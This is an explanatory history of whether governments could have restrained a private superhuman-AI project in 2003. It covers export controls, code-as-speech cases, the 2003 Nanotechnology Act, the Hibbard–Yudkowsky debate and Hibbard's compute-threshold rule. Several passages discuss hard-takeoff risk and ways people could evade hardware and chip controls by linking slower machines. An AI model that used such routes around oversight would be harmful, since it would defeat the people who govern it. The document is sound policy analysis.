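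Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found the reasons for the 2002 increase weak. Relying on what the industry told it, the administration had predicted that ten companies would soon sell computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, enough to reach the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one.

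A buyer could also get around the threshold by linking smaller machines. Added together, the ratings of 16 of the faster desktops of 2004 would exceed the limit of 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's earlier *Export Controls* called the system ineffective for this reason. The State Department agreed that linking had made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that linked machines could not match a single powerful computer. The difference mattered less for calculations that divide easily among many machines.

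Officials also struggled to check where exported computers ended up. Russia evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and it took two years of negotiations to get them moved to a commercial centre in the same town. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Commerce Department official told Congress in January 2002 that about 700 inspections of exported computers were overdue.

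European governments controlled much the same goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries. Its list included "neural computers", meaning hardware that imitates nerve cells. But each member decided which exports to license, and export rules did not stop a laboratory from buying a computer in its own country.

### Secret patents and cryptography papers

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covered private inventors who applied for a patent. If a defence agency decided that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office had to withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Anyone who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. British law also allowed secrecy when publication might endanger public safety. An inventor who never applied for a patent would not normally receive an order.

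In 1978, the NSA used this law to impose secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a Seattle group that had invented a voice scrambler. Both orders ended within months, after public protests. The previous year, an NSA employee had warned a professional society that discussing cryptography, the science of codes, at international conferences might break the rules on arms exports. Stanford's lawyers then advised Martin Hellman to present two papers himself instead of having his graduate students do it.

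The NSA then sought a compromise with the universities. In 1981, a panel that included researchers and an NSA lawyer recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida dissented. In 1989, Xerox held back a paper by Merkle after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

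Reagan had meanwhile limited what agencies could demand from universities. In a 1985 directive, he left the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted as far as possible and told agencies to classify work if national security required control. A similar review of AI papers would also have been hard to staff. The NSA employed many of the world's best cryptographers, who could recognise a dangerous result, but no agency had comparable experts on general intelligence.

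### Source code as speech

In the 1990s, the dispute over cryptography moved to the courts. The government required a licence to export encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, but not to export a book containing the same code. Posting the software on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he could not post it without a licence. In 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she found in 1997 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior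 restraint because they made people get permission before speaking. A panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the western states agreed in May 1999, holding that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to communicate.

The court withdrew that decision less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Before they heard it, the government exempted publicly available encryption code from the licence requirement, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of them and said that regulators did not want an email every time collaborating researchers changed an algorithm.

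Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). A legal blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), attributed the outcome to the government's habit of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Bernstein could publish his code, but the case left no lasting appeals court decision that other programmers could cite.

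Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, did win a lasting decision on whether code is speech. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs would need an export licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not strike down the export rules, because the government had just changed them, and returned the case to a lower court.

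The judges also accepted that national security could outweigh the right to publish code, but the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". A law against publishing AI source code would have been hard to defend under that test in 2003, when nobody had built the kind of machine that Joy and Yudkowsky feared.

Neither case decided whether the government could forbid someone to run a program. A limit on running certain software, or on the hardware used to run it, would probably have been easier to defend because it would have restricted conduct more than the exchange of ideas. European governments had somewhat more freedom to restrict speech, since the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions necessary for national security and public safety. But Britain's Export Control Act of 2002 protected ordinary scientific communication unless restricting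 it was necessary.

### Product safety and liability

Safety regulators could act when an AI became part of a product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could order a recall of a dangerous household robot, and the FDA could refuse to approve software that controlled a medical device. These powers covered privately funded products, but generally not an experimental program that stayed in its developer's office.

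Courts could make developers pay for injuries, but the victim usually had to prove carelessness or a defect. A 1985 European directive made producers liable for defective products even if they had taken care. But lawyers disagreed about whether software alone was a product, and most European countries excused producers who could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers might have had a strong claim to this exemption if their AI behaved in a way nobody had foreseen.

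A judge could also order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it caused harm, but the person asking usually had to show that serious injury was likely and imminent. A neighbour who asked a court to shut down an AI project in 2003 would have struggled to show this, because most AI researchers would have testified that the project would not succeed.

### What could officials have done about a small private project in 2003?

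Suppose the private group from the start of this history has six programmers, $500,000 from a wealthy donor and 20 new desktop computers. It takes no public money, so no agency can threaten to withdraw a grant, and Congress cannot end the project by cutting its budget, as it did with TIA. If each computer runs at 10,000 MTOPS, simple addition gives a total of 200,000 MTOPS, which is above the export threshold. But the computers stay in the office, so the group needs no licence. It could even send half of them to a partner in Moscow, because the threshold applies to each machine separately.

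The group could avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Its program is not encryption software, so posting the code online would not normally require a licence. It has no human subjects or customers for a review board or safety regulator to protect. If the group is a charity, as SIAI was, a state attorney general could investigate whether it had misspent donations, but it is using the money to build an AI, as its donors intended.

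The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president demand information from private businesses about industries important to national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems. In 2003, a similar demand might have revealed what the group was doing, but the power to demand information did not let officials stop research on the grounds that it might produce a superhuman machine.

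Criminal law would have applied if an AI program broke into other people's computers. Police could then have obtained a warrant and seized the equipment. That might have been soon enough to limit the damage from an ordinary program, but in a hard takeoff it could have been too late.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands in 2026

Governments' existing powers reach much further into companies that sell AI to the public. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) linked the demands to growing public concern about the most advanced AI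 models.

Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to one person familiar with the investigation cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same person said that the FTC planned to approach outside AI organisations and make executives testify. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

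The FTC has had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as whether a product's safeguards work. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. If a company refuses a demand for evidence, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

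The FTC has a way to see internal safety records, though no official in 2003 was likely to request them from an AI project. It can also order a company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. But the agency has to connect the danger with harm to consumers or with misleading claims, and its authority over genuine nonprofits is limited. It would have little to investigate at a research group with no customers or advertising.

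## What did the US Congress do about superhuman AI in 2003?

In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law on 3 December. It required the federal government to consider superhuman AI, meaning machines more intelligent than people, while funding nanotechnology research. But the act gave nobody the power to stop or restrict such an AI, and the powers governments already had all came from laws about other subjects.

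Superhuman AI got into a nanotechnology law largely because of Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California on the House Committee on Science. He counted genetic engineering and computer engineering as "wet" and "dry" branches of nanotechnology, and thought either might produce a new kind of intelligence.

### The hearing of 9 April 2003

The committee was considering a bill, H.R. 766, to expand and coordinate federal nanotechnology research. On 9 April it held a hearing on what the technology might do to society. The briefing paper for members described Joy's essay and *Prey*, a recent thriller by Michael Crichton about swarms of tiny intelligent robots. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, said that Congress rarely took the opportunity to think about the consequences of technological change.

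Four witnesses testified. Kurzweil appeared as an inventor and forecaster, and Christine Peterson as president of the Foresight Institute. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had written about technology and politics for decades.

In the transcript of the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Sherman called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe". He ranked it above nuclear fusion because human intelligence had produced fusion. Less than ten years after Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about nuclear explosives, the world needed a system to stop their spread. Sherman wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's descendant or its competitor,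 and imagined a Neanderthal asking much the same question on first meeting a modern human.

Sherman also described the war in Iraq as a "technology control project", meant to keep the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science. American troops took Baghdad on the day of the hearing, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was briefing other members of Congress in another room. Sherman said that anyone who thought it foolish to control science should talk to the soldiers.

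The Iraq War showed that a powerful government would use force to control a technology. It also became a warning about verification, because the United States had given stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons as a main reason for invading, and the occupying forces never found those stockpiles.

Sherman had used up his time, so he asked each witness for just the number of years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed every known human's. He advised them to choose a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it.

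Kurzweil said 26 years (2029), and Colvin said 45 (2048). Winner said, "I hope never." Peterson said 25 to 30 years and added that she was surprised to hear the question in Congress.

These were quick guesses from four people, two of whom were well known for bold predictions. Colvin, the only nanotechnology researcher among them, gave the latest date and later told the committee that such possibilities were too distant to study with much accuracy. Winner was expressing a wish. He thought the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that research was heading towards a successor to the human species, and asked why taxpayers should pay for it. Kurzweil replied that people would use the technology to enhance themselves, as some Parkinson's patients already did with brain implants.

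Three of the four witnesses told a congressional committee to expect superhuman intelligence within about 45 years. No member then asked who could stop a project that was about to create it.

### Who should judge new technology?

The sharpest disagreement of the morning was over who should assess new technologies. Winner argued that the people who stand to gain from a technology usually speak first and loudest. He blamed the collapse of support for nuclear power on experts who had planned it for years without being open about costs, safety and waste.

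Winner wanted Congress to set up small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries. The panels would study documents, hear from researchers and critics, and write reports with policy advice. The National Science Foundation was already paying for experiments with such panels. Winner had less faith in professional ethicists, who he thought became too friendly with the scientists they worked beside and rarely said no to them. He also suggested new transnational institutions, since the research was happening in many countries.

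Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, disliked the idea of "sociology and literature majors" setting goals for engineers. He called bureaucracy "the most effective method ever devised" for turning "pure energy into solid waste". He expected the panels to give a platform to the technology's most unreasonable opponents, and he distrusted giving power to anyone who claimed to know the public interest.

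Kurzweil tried to reassure Rohrabacher by distinguishing "dialogue and debate on the one hand and regulation on the other". He shared Rohrabacher's concern about excessive regulation, but he thought open discussion would reveal problems early and might prevent the kind of public hostility that genetically modified food had met in Europe.

This was an easy compromise because a panel that only held discussions could not delay anyone's research. Winner's citizens would have had no more power, since they too would only have given advice. Winner and Rohrabacher mostly disagreed about whom Congress should listen to, and neither said who would write or enforce rules.

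David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, came closest to claiming that Congress should set the rules for AI research. He described two extremes in restricting science: the nuclear test ban treaty, which prohibits a type of experiment and which he thought had done good, and the Church's treatment of Galileo. Congress was already trying to find the right place between them for stem cell research and human cloning, and he did not think scientists had a stronger vote than anyone else. He said of drawing such lines, "That is our business," but did not suggest where to draw one for AI.

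The witnesses did not call for immediate regulation even of ordinary nanotechnology. Colvin told the committee that researchers needed to study the new materials before anyone regulated them. Peterson expected voluntary safety rules, such as those her institute had drafted, to gradually become legal requirements.

Peterson also argued against delaying the most advanced work, which aimed to build large objects with every atom in a chosen place. If such a project started soon, it would have to be large, so other countries could monitor it fairly easily. As tools improved, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were hard to monitor. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AI and cheaper computers. Peterson drew a more practical conclusion, that democracies should fund one large, open project and develop ways to verify arms control alongside it.

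### How Sherman's amendments fared

Colvin had told the committee that the United States would spend nearly $1 billion on nanotechnology that year. She guessed that less than 1 per cent of that money would go to studying nanotechnology's social, ethical and environmental effects. She recommended a target of 3 to 5 per cent, like the one the Department of Energy had used in the Human Genome Project.

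The committee met on 1 May to amend the bill, which authorised $2.36 billion over three years. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat whose Houston district included Rice University, proposed reserving at least 5 per cent of that money, about $118 million, for research on social and ethical questions. The committee rejected the proposal by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Members had disagreed about whether Congress should fix the amount at all, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003).

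Sherman thought the decision was shortsighted. Einstein's letter had come only six years before the first atomic bombs, and Sherman said in The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) that "the Einsteins out there" should give the public more warning this time. But he was not sure that computers would be the problem. He doubted that engineers could make a self-aware, ambitious machine, whereas genetic engineers were starting with living material that already had both traits. He asked whether people would accept a 900-pound creature with two 50-pound brains as one of their own and play soccer with it. Such examples got attention, but they also made the subject easy to treat as science fiction.

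Several of his other amendments passed by voice vote. One added "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the social and ethical concerns that the research programme had to address. Another ordered the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, to study within six years whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, including for its use in AI. A third, written with Bell, required the government to report each year how much it spent on ethical and social questions.

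In its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Committee on Science said that this research should cover technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". The report also records the defeat, again by voice vote, of an amendment by Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas that would have required citizens' panels.

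The full House debated the bill on 7 May for almost three hours, mostly about its possible effects on society, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). In the Congressional Record (2003), Sherman says that a new level of intelligence might become "our protector" or "our competitor", or might regard people as pets. He did not expect this within the decade, but he argued for an early start because he thought it would take more than a decade to work out how to respond. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

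The Senate's own bill, S. 189, became law. It included both of Sherman's provisions on AI, with some changes in wording.

### What did the Act require?

Section 2(b)(10) of the US Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that people considered ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while developing the technology. These concerns included the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

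The Act required the government to do four things about such concerns: fund research on them and publicise the results, require the programme's new interdisciplinary research centres to work on them, combine this work with technical research as far as possible, and hold regular public discussions. The Act suggested citizens' panels for these discussions, so Winner's idea did become law, though as an option.

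Congress did not define an AI that "exceeds human capacity". Pocket calculators had exceeded human capacity at arithmetic for decades, and a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Researchers only had to consider the subject, so they didn't need a test to identify superhuman AI, but an official would have needed one to license or ban it.

The clause also covered only AI that nanotechnology helped to produce, so a new program running on ordinary computers would not obviously count. On a generous reading, though, the clause has come to cover most advanced AI, because nanotechnology usually means work with structures smaller than 100 nanometres, and manufacturers have sold processors with parts below that size since about 2004.

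Section 5(c) ordered a single study of whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies". Congress listed six subjects for it, including self-replicating machines, encryption and, in section 5(c)(6), "the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence". The National Research Council, the academy's research arm, was to do the study as part of a wider review of the programme due by June 2005, much sooner than the six years in the House bill. Congress asked only whether standards were needed, and the Act did not oblige any agency to follow the findings.

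Set against the five parts of authority, the Act provided the following:

| Part of authority | What the Act provided |
|---|---|
| Making rules | Goals and priorities for the government's own research programme |
| Jurisdiction | Federal agencies, and researchers who took the programme's money |
| Checking | Annual spending reports, an advisory panel and an outside review every three years |
| Penalties | None for dangerous research |
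| Legitimacy | Support from both parties, and public discussions |

The programme's research centres were the only research groups that had to address ethics, as a condition of their public funding. Congress created no licences or inspectors for AI projects. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, found that the House bill contained no private-sector mandates, or enforceable duties on companies.

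The budget also suggests that Congress mainly wanted to promote the technology. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Only the Environmental Protection Agency was mainly a regulator, and its share was less than 1 per cent. The officials who had to consider the dangers of superhuman AI also had to keep the United States ahead of other countries and speed up commercial use. Winner had warned the committee about putting the assessment of a technology too close to its promoters.

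The Act changed nothing for the private group of 2003, which took no public money. The government could not even require the group to discuss ethics.

### What became of the AI study

The National Research Council published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006, after the deadline. The committee's work on responsible development focused on whether nanomaterials might harm people's health or the environment. It found that scientists knew too little about these risks, and it recommended more research. None of its recommendations dealt with AI.

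Congress therefore never got a proper answer to the question in section 5(c)(6). The structure of the review made this likely. AI was the last of six subjects in one study. The same committee also had to evaluate the whole programme on 13 other points and study separately whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful devices. Harm from nanoparticles was also a more urgent problem, since companies were already putting them in sunscreens and cosmetics. The Act had ordered the study only once, so later reviews did not have to return to the subject.

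The public discussions produced a little more. In 2008, a research centre at Arizona State University, funded by the National Science Foundation, organised citizens' panels in six places on using new technologies to enhance human abilities. The panels were close to what Winner had proposed, but they dealt more with changes to people than with independent machines, and they could only make recommendations.

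The clause on AI "which exceeds human capacity" is still law, in section 7501 of title 15 of the US Code. The Act's spending authorisations ran out in 2008, but Congress has kept funding the nanotechnology programme through its annual budgets. In principle, the officials who run the programme must still consider superhuman AI.

### The advisers Congress had lost

Until 1995, Congress could have given Sherman's question to its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to explain to its members the likely effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering. One, a 1985 report on information technology research, included a case study of AI.

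Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committees asked it for studies, and its staff consulted outside experts, companies and interest groups. Its reports usually set out several policies that Congress could adopt, with the likely effects of each, and left the choice to the members. After the Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections, they ended the office's funding, about $22 million a year, to save money. Critics also complained that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the same work.

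The National Research Council was an imperfect substitute for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It relied on committees of volunteer experts, who normally tried to agree on a single set of recommendations. Under the 2003 Act, it also received instructions through the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which was part of the programme it was reviewing. Congress would have dealt more directly with the OTA. If an OTA study had skipped the AI question, the committee that requested it could have complained to the office's board, which consisted entirely of members of Congress.

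A report from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) might have explained to members of Congress how to monitor an AI project, which existing laws applied and what a licence would cost. It might equally have concluded that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about, as most AI researchers then believed. The OTA could not regulate anyone, so Congress would still have had to pass a law and find an agency to enforce it.

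Some of this work later moved to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, which carried out a trial technology assessment in 2002 on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. The GAO set up a much larger science and technology team in 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

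## Could a new agency have written and enforced a rule?

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on two mailing lists about whether the government should regulate AI. Hibbard wanted an agency that would monitor projects and enforce rules. Yudkowsky thought the agency would enforce the wrong rules. By the end of the month, Hibbard had drafted a regulation with a compute threshold for learning machines, about 20 years before governments adopted similar thresholds.

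### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

Yudkowsky had given his reasons two years earlier, in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He argued that the most advanced projects would probably have the most capable researchers, who were also the most likely to make an AI safe. He thought that if Congress or a committee took over, it would enforce whichever guidelines its members found most plausible.

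He expected them to find bad guidelines plausible. Everyone he had heard propose a mandatory feature for AI wanted it to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought absolute rules were popular because they are comforting, and because people imagine that a machine will want to dominate them, as an ambitious human might. In his own design, the AI treated its programmers' instructions as evidence of what they meant, so that it could correct their mistakes. Legislators who wanted to restrain a hostile machine would see that freedom as a loophole and close it.

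He also disliked the idea of a review board of distinguished scientists. He accepted that a board that understood AI safety less well than the average researcher could still do some good, but only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. If nine of ten leading projects knew more than the board, it would improve one and get in the way of the other nine. He asked why a committee that could not work out how to build an AI should be able to work out how to make one safe.

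The same example can support a board. If a single careless project could destroy humanity, as Yudkowsky believed, improving the worst of the ten might justify considerable inconvenience to the others. He also wrote that once computing power was extremely cheap, humanity might survive competition among ten first-rank projects but not among a hundred. With more projects, it is more likely that the researchers on at least one of them know less than the board.

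Yudkowsky's last objection was that he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. He compared a law requiring Friendly AI to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that work independently. Programmers who understand modularity will try to write that way anyway, and the law can only force the others to write code that looks modular. An inspector could check some features of Yudkowsky's own design but could not tell whether the programmers had deceived themselves about their motives.

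Yudkowsky held rules to a very high standard because he thought a single failure could leave no chance to try again. A rule that only improved the odds did not impress him much, though building codes are worth having even if they can't guarantee that a house will never burn down. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the work, and selective support for the projects SIAI thought safest.

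### Why did Hibbard want an agency?

Hibbard (2003) replied to this passage in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 9 May, a month after Sherman's hearing. He called SIAI's neglect of politics "a fundamental error", citing history as evidence that it is dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions. He cited the passage as section 4.2.1, but it is 6.2.1 in the edition now online.

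Hibbard agreed that individual researchers would have the important ideas, and that many of them would want to benefit everyone. But he did not expect them to decide what the most powerful AIs were for. They would publish their ideas, sell them or work for a wealthy employer. A government might also seize the research, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers that only large organisations could own, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would build them to pursue profit, and governments to pursue political and military power.

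Hibbard thought that only a democratic government under pressure from a strong public movement could make such organisations protect everyone's interests. He compared the rules he wanted to existing ones on dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution. He knew that researchers might see his rules as interference. Members of SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the singularity, had already reacted that way when they discussed the testimony to Sherman's committee.

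Hibbard's forecast about ownership was good, and some companies now spend far more than $5 billion on data centres. But his remedy had an obvious weakness, because he listed the government among the dangerous organisations it was supposed to restrain. He relied on voters to hold it accountable.

### What did they disagree about?

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard feared organisations with selfish aims, but Yudkowsky thought that few people wanted to destroy the world and that the real danger was an accident. A company might assume that an AI does as it is told, and treat the choice of who gives the orders as the important question. The AI would then do something nobody had intended. Yudkowsky described people who argued over the AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

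He did not think rules could prevent this. He could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves. Even willing researchers would need a long time to learn his methods. He wrote that there was "not a chance" of forcing someone who opposed Friendly AI to build one.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he saw behind the call for regulation and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003) replied to each one on 11 May.

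| Assumption that Yudkowsky rejected | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", since an intelligent system considers the long-term effects of its actions |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones |
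| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He had not said this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| Anyone can give an AI any values they like | He had never called safe AI easy |
| Government staff can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | The public already expects government staff to do this for nuclear power |
| Officials can identify design choices that set builders against the public, and overruling the builders is worth losing some of their expertise | An AI built for profit could enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory could kill many people |

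An agency would have depended most on its staff being able to judge a design. Nuclear power shows that officials can supervise a difficult technology, but nuclear inspectors can measure temperature and radiation, and they know roughly what a failing reactor looks like. In 2003 there was no artificial general intelligence for inspectors to measure. Hibbard later improved his answer by requiring designers to convince the inspectors that a design was safe, as the makers of other dangerous technologies must. Inspectors would refuse to approve a design they could not understand.

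Ben Goertzel, who was developing the Novamente system, suggested on 23 May that the dispute was really about how fast AI would improve. Regulation and careful peer review might help if progress was gradual, but not in a hard takeoff. Hibbard (2003), in a message of 26 May, expected the first truly intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to follow years or decades after that. He argued that a machine could not reason properly about horses until it had connected the word to their sight, sound and smell, and that it would then need long experience to develop good judgement, as people do. He admitted that planning regulation would be pointless if the change came too fast for governments to react.

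Hibbard's timetable also meant that the agency did not need to start work yet. He wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" while there were many experiments and nothing close to real intelligence. So even the strongest advocate of an agency in this debate would have left the private group of 2003 alone until it, or someone else, made a breakthrough. He thought the public would soon hear of any breakthrough because the United States was an open society with many whistleblowers.

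He disagreed that regulation would let illegal projects win, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while legal projects would have the resources of large companies and the state. He could imagine a federal project on the scale of the defence budget, then about $400 billion a year, once the public had seen intelligent machines and become frightened.

### Hibbard's draft regulation

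On the same day, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". He added that the regulation had to improve the chances of a safe singularity. Hibbard (2003) accepted the challenge in a message of 29 May, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

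Hibbard's one-sentence rule would have required any machine that could learn and carry out at least N mathematical operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. A reinforcement value is what a learning system treats as a reward. A program that learns chess, for example, might get a reward for each win and gradually change its play to win more often. Hibbard wanted the reward to come from people's happiness.

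Hibbard defined the terms. A machine was learning if its responses to the same kinds of input changed over time. To measure happiness, experts on human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be 10¹⁵, or a million billion, based on various experts' opinions. He wanted a figure high enough to exclude ordinary software but low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they did not learn. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used it. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

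Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above N, just as only the government could build nuclear weapons. Its project would resemble the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs and enough money to attract talented people who might otherwise join an illegal group. In the looser version, private projects could also get a licence, but inspectors would work inside their design teams. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee design reviews in both versions.

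Hibbard proposed to start the search for illegal projects with chips, which are everywhere but which few factories can make. Manufacturers would build a circuit into every chip above a certain speed to detect when someone had linked many of them to work on one problem. The chips would then stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. A group of computer companies was already discussing similar circuits to protect copyright, a use he opposed. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of the fastest chips and supply them only to certified computing centres.

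The police would also look for the people involved. An ambitious project needs many experts, and Hibbard expected that some would take bribes, or quarrel and report one another. For projects abroad, he suggested treaties and an international inspectorate.

This was much more detailed than anything Joy had written about enforcement, but it was still incomplete. Hibbard named no fine or prison sentence, so the only definite penalty was that the chips would switch themselves off. He also gave a central role to the National Academies, which could advise but not give orders.

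### How high was the threshold?

In 2003 nobody could have broken Hibbard's rule, because N, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, was 25 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Earth Simulator. Hibbard argued that the first intelligent machine would probably appear in a very large facility, and the example he gave ran at the Earth Simulator's speed, 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. The private group's 20 desktops could manage perhaps 2 × 10¹¹ between them, and N was about 5,000 times that. No supercomputer passed N until IBM's Roadrunner did in 2008.

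Hibbard set the limit for a single chip at N divided by 1,000 or 10,000, which is 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second. An ordinary chip in 2001 ran at about 10⁹, according to Yudkowsky, and doubled in speed every couple of years. At that rate, chips would have reached the lower limit in about 2014 and the higher one in about 2021. Hibbard thought 10¹² would be plenty for pictures and sound, the main reasons to have a fast chip at home. But graphics cards for video games passed 10¹² in 2008, and from then on an agency that kept the limit would have had to license home computers built for games.

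One AI chip can now reach N. Nvidia rates its H100, introduced in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Under Hibbard's rule, anyone who used a single H100 to train a program would need an exemption or a happiness detector. The chip's speed is less than a tenth of that in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic that engineers use to rank supercomputers. Hibbard did not say which kind of operation counted, so an agency would have had to decide.

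Hibbard listed three "wild cards" that could defeat his plan. In the first, a new technology such as quantum computing lets anyone with $100 million build machines that run at 10³⁰ operations per second. In the second, Novamente reaches human-level intelligence at only 10¹¹ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of N. In the third, Saddam Hussein, whom American forces were still hunting, buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles with four lorryloads of $100 bills and hires brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

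The PlayStation example had some basis in fact. Sony rated the console at about 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, so a million of them would have had a combined speed of six times N. Each console's processor was too slow to need one of Hibbard's detection circuits, so none would have raised an alarm. A university in Illinois had just built a supercomputer by linking about 70 of the consoles. Linking a million would have been far harder, and the consoles would have spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. But anyone who could buy enough slow chips could avoid the circuits, just as buyers could get around export controls by linking ordinary desktops. To catch such a buyer, Hibbard would have had to rely on informers or on someone noticing the order.

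Yudkowsky had less reason to object to the threshold than to the rest of the draft. In his reply of 10 May, he agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because they might make it possible to build an AI by brute force. He had also complained that Joy's ban would stop researchers while chips kept improving, but Hibbard's plan restricted the chips as well.

### Speed and total computation

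Hibbard's N measured a machine's speed in operations per second, but modern laws mostly measure total computation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts all the operations a developer uses to train a model.

A machine running at N for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, would perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs the strictest safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hibbard's machine would need more than 300 years to perform that many. Ten thousand H100s could do it in about a month, even at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

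| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Compared with a machine running at N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft (2003) | Speed of a learning machine | 10¹⁵ operations per second | The same |
| US executive order (2023) | Speed of a group of linked computers | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 times as fast |
| US executive order (2023) | Total training computation | 10²⁶ operations | About 3,200 years of work |
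| EU AI Act (2024) | Total training computation | 10²⁵ operations | About 320 years of work |
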